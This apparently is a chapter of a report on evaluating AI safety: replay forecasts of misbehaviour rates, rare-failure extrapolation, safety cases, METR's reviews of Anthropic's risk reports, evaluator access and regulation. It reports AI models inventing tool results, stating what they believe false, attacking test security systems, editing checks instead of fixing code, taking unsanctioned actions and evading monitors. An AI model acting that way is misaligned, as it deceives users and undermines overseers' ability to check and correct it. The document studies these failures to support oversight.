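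Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for the intrusions mentioned in the previous section, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion. That intrusion happened in January, but the company found it only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed.

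The rate of such intrusions depends greatly on the denominator. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. To estimate the risk in future tests, a company would have to count only the runs in which a model had internet access and a task that could lead to a break-in. The smallest denominator, 141,000, comes closest to this, but it leaves out the fourth intrusion.

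Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly because they asked it not to, and gave less detail about each case than it normally would. Other developers may have had similar incidents that they never found or never disclosed. Ranking companies by their published incidents would therefore favour those that searched least.

### Replaying real conversations

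A developer can also use old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. This solves the problem of the missing denominator, because the developer knows exactly how many conversations it has examined. OpenAI's researchers describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Draw a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and remove anything that identifies the user.
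2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model grade each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.

The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results. They tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked in GPT-5.4.

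| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Producing hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
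| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row would have been very useful. It predicted that false statements about tools would triple, and they did, to about one reply in 480. The last forecast was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction.

Replay was good at predicting whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common from one model to the next. It was correct in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 7.

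The assumption that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than this baseline on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so the baseline was nearly right for them. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer on 8. This favours replay, since developers mostly want to know about changes, but they can't tell in advance which forecasts to trust.

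The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table also came too late to affect the release. The researchers registered an earlier set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, but it did no better than assuming no change either. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the set in the table on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They had not yet looked at the results, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them.

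To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Because the model and users were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the calculator error. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Part of the problem was that the researchers generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since corrected.

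A close match between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that either number is right, because the same grader produced both. A grader that misses some kind of deception before release will also miss it afterwards. False alarms matter too when the behaviour is this rare. Wrongly flagging one reply in 100,000 would barely affect the first row of the table, but it could account for more than half of a rate of 1.7 per 100,000.

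Replay is hardest for agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. The researchers therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, and had another model judge which of two versions of a session was real. When the simulator had little information, it fooled the judge in 11.6% of pairs. When it had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, it fooled the judge in 49.5%, about as often as if the judge were guessing at random. A developer could use a simulation like this to run newer models through the Philadelphia session as far as the form, without sending anything to the police.

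Privacy limits which conversations developers can replay and who can replay them. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through the developer interface. The forecasts may therefore be poor for a company that uses the model to process confidential contracts. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, so often only the company that made the model has the most informative evidence.

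Outsiders can use public conversations instead. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that ChatGPT users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a company's claims, though nobody has shown that the method works equally well for other developers' models.

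Replay also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Changes in users' requests and in ChatGPT's instructions may both have contributed. If a new model can do something the old one could not, people will start conversations that the old records don't contain.

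### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose 1% of conversations are about medicines, and a developer replays 100,000 of these and finds five dangerous answers. That is 50 per million conversations about medicines, or 0.5 per million conversations overall. An ordinary sample of 100,000 would probably have contained no such answer.

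The correction works only for risks the developer knew where to look for. If the developer also replays 100,000 of the other conversations and finds no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 30 failures per million for that group, 60 times the rate it measured.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, even if it never did so in the test. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write next, so someone who can see these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. For behaviour that can take many forms, the researchers have to sample responses repeatedly.

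Most queries have a negligible chance of failure, so the risk comes mainly from the worst few. As the number of queries *n* grows, the highest failure probability among them, *p*, grows too. Jones and colleagues found that it does so in a regular way, which can be written as

−ln *p* ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

*C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In the table's invented example, that factor is one half.

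| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer that tested 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows. The worst query gives the second row, and the tenth worst gives roughly the first, because about one query in a hundred is at least that bad. The developer could then extend the pattern to estimate the other rows. If it had sent each query only once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures and might have concluded that the model was safe.

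Jones and colleagues report that they could predict when bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could therefore forecast behaviour across at most a million, which is still far fewer than a popular chatbot receives.

Small errors in the factor matter more the further the results are extrapolated beyond the test. If the factor in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about 6% of the time, not 14%. Errors of this size are to be expected because the estimate uses only the few worst queries in the test.

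The forecast can fail completely if the queries a system receives in use differ in kind from those in the test. An attacker who searches for the worst queries may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would encounter only after billions of attempts. A rare kind of situation can also have its own failure rate, unrelated to the pattern in other situations. A forecast based on 1,000 random web pages, none containing a police form, would have had no data for predicting the false tip in Philadelphia.

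## Trustworthiness: from test results to justified reliance

Trustworthiness is whatever would justify relying on an AI system for a stated purpose. A forecast of how often the system will fail is not enough to justify that reliance. A chatbot that gets one answer in 200 wrong may be fine for drafting a newsletter that an editor checks, but dangerous for checking drug doses. Before using it for doses, a hospital would also want to know which errors it makes, whether a pharmacist would catch them, and whether next month's version will behave the same way.

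People can easily trust the wrong system, so their trust doesn't show that a system is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, not simply to trust more. Reliability on its own doesn't make a system trustworthy either, since an agent that always edits the checks instead of fixing the program is consistent.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

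In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trust, in her account, means relying on other people's good will and accepting that they could do harm. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but they were relying only on his habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust.

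Mark Ryan applied this distinction to machines in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argues that an AI system has no feelings towards its users and can't be held responsible for what it does, so people can rely on it but can't properly trust it. He also argues that calling it trustworthy draws attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it. Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) suggests a related objection. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it, and relying on them to meet it. On this view, a system that can't make commitments is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

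One reply replaces the commitment with a stated standard. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls this standard a contract, and counts a system as trustworthy with respect to a contract if the system can keep it. A user's trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a chatbot for its confident tone would trust it just as much if its answers got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even when the answers are right.

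This reply is good enough for testing, because testers can check a contract, but it doesn't answer Ryan's point about responsibility. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, only the company can apologise, pay compensation or fix the product. So anyone who relies on the system also relies on the company to test each version, disclose bad results and withdraw a model that fails. The company's past conduct is better evidence that it will do these things than any benchmark score.

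### One score or several

Early attempts to measure trustworthiness covered many properties at once. DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight properties, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with jailbreaks, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. TrustLLM (2024) compared 16 models on six properties. The models tested in both studies are now long out of date. TrustGen, a 2025 successor from many of the same researchers, generates new test cases instead of relying on a fixed list. For current models, Gray Swan's tracker reports cheating, jailbreaks and other hazards separately.

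A buyer with many scores will want to combine them, and the way the buyer combines them can change which system ranks higher. Suppose two systems have these chances of handling a case properly on each of four properties.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 95, 95, 95, 20 | 75, 75, 75, 75 |
| Average | 76.25 | 75 |
| Minimum | 20 | 75 |
| Chance of passing one case of each kind, if independent | 17% | 32% |

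The average is the right summary when the four kinds of case come up equally often, every failure does about the same amount of harm, and the harms add up. A company that used the system for four kinds of routine paperwork and corrected its mistakes would have slightly fewer to correct with System A. If the kind that A handles badly made up 40% of the work and the others 20% each, A's weighted average would drop to 65 and B's would be higher. The weights should therefore reflect how often each kind of case comes up and how much harm a failure does.

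The minimum is better when one failure can outweigh every success, or when an opponent chooses where to attack. If System A's 20 is for resisting requests for help with a biological weapon, accuracy on history questions doesn't make up for it. An attacker will target that weakness, where System A fails four times in five.

The minimum also has problems. It rises only when the lowest score improves, and a trivial property can determine it. Measurement noise also tends to lower it. If a system's true score is 75 on all four properties and each measurement has a standard error of three points, the lowest measured score will be about 72 on average. The scores also mean little to a buyer who doesn't know how hard each test was.

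For most purposes, it is better to set a separate threshold for each property and compare averages only among systems that pass every threshold. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets such a threshold for known jailbreaks, while Artificial Analysis' Safety Index averages refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

### The safety case

Engineers in other industries use a more demanding method, called a safety case, to get from test results to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators must explain what could go wrong and why their precautions are sufficient, not just show that they followed a list of rules.

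Anthropic tried out this kind of argument in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of its models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 Risk Report is much longer. Anthropic divides the part on misalignment into eight claims:

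1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
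6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one even if the misalignment is pervasive.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Test results bear on only some of these claims. Capability tests bear on the first, behavioural audits on the third, and tests of the company's monitoring on the fifth and sixth. Evidence for the third also comes from experience with earlier models and from experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong. The seventh is mostly a matter of judgement, because no test can rule out an overlooked danger.

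Suppose a developer puts the chance of dangerous misalignment at 5%, the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it at 30%. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.3%, but this is valid only if each estimate assumes the earlier conditions hold. A misaligned model capable of causing a catastrophe may also be good at evading monitors. If it always evaded them, the risk would be 1%, even though each estimate might look well supported on its own.

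A safety case can also end up defending a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. One remedy is to have someone else try to find flaws in the argument.

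### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

As of 15 July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training.

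A surveyor might likewise agree with a town council that an old bridge is safe, but only because nothing heavier than a bicycle uses it, without accepting the council's argument that the steel is sound. The surveyor would stop agreeing once the council let lorries across. In the invented calculation above, if the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe rose from 20% to 80%, the risk would quadruple to 1.2%, even if the model's alignment and the safeguards stayed the same. Such a rise could happen soon, given how fast METR finds capabilities growing.

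Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. As with a clean audit, this limits how reassuring the report's conclusion of low risk should be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is not low. If the report's methods would produce that conclusion 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is not, the conclusion should reduce the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 16%.

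The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the document, which included examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public version would probably have had too much confidence in the safeguards. The examples did not change the overall conclusion, which depended mostly on capability, but they removed one reason to expect it to stay true.

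METR calls this review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

In May, METR (2026) had also agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. The conclusion was that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Opus 4.6 was being used inside Anthropic. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original evidence alone, but its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field indicated that the model couldn't do so.

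By November the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, this time for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

How much weight a test result deserves also depends on who ran the test, what they could see and what they had to gain or lose.

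| Tester | Usual access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including training data and unreleased versions | Wants to release the model, but suffers if it fails badly |
| Government body | Public products, or special versions that the developer agrees to provide | Has nothing to sell, but may need the developer's cooperation |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract covers | Wants the next contract |
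| Independent group | From the public product to nearly everything an employee sees | Wants to be credible, but also to keep its access |

Developers have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to make a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

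A government body doesn't need the developer's permission if it tests the public product in secret, as the GAO did, but it then sees only the finished system. Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions during the institute's cyber tests, and both Anthropic and the institute investigated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report from the institute, so readers could compare the developer's explanation with that of an organisation that doesn't sell models.

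Contractors and independent groups are harder to tell apart. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November include one with Goodfire, whose findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

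Since October 2026, independent evaluators have been able to see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said that evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

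But more access also gives a company more to redact. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from a few noted exceptions, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

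OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research allow six people to work inside the company for four months. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

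Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not one because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

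These ties are a weakness, although they evidently didn't stop METR from publishing harsh criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. METR's lack of authority is the more serious problem. Unlike a bank supervisor, it can't order a company to change what it does and can only publish its findings.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit these claims, because an auditor needs a settled standard and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue over it and standards can develop. Companies reply that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. That may be true of training methods, but it is a weaker reason to withhold examples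 of monitoring failures that a company has already fixed.

### A test result that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

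The previous version had done very well on similar tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four weeks before the news, called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date. In one test, the researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer that skipped the tests because it assumed the next version would be at least as good would have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

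OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6 Astra itself, for a different reason. In early August, OpenAI's tests couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company held back parts of development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then released the model. Better filters and monitoring can at least partly make up for a dangerous capability, but a deceptive model needs further training or replacement.

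OpenAI now also requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them. This matters because a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer sees it, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

A test that can stop a release is much better evidence of a company's commitments than one whose results are only reported in a system card. As with audits, though, repeated use weakens that evidence. If an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck and a company submits three such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 27%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had a low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. That result is useful partly because the scenarios came from outside OpenAI.

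OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself, and a company can change its standard. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

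### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some testing compulsory. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

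The article sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum score, and it doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does generally call for independent external evaluation. It makes exceptions for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

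California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by stating that.
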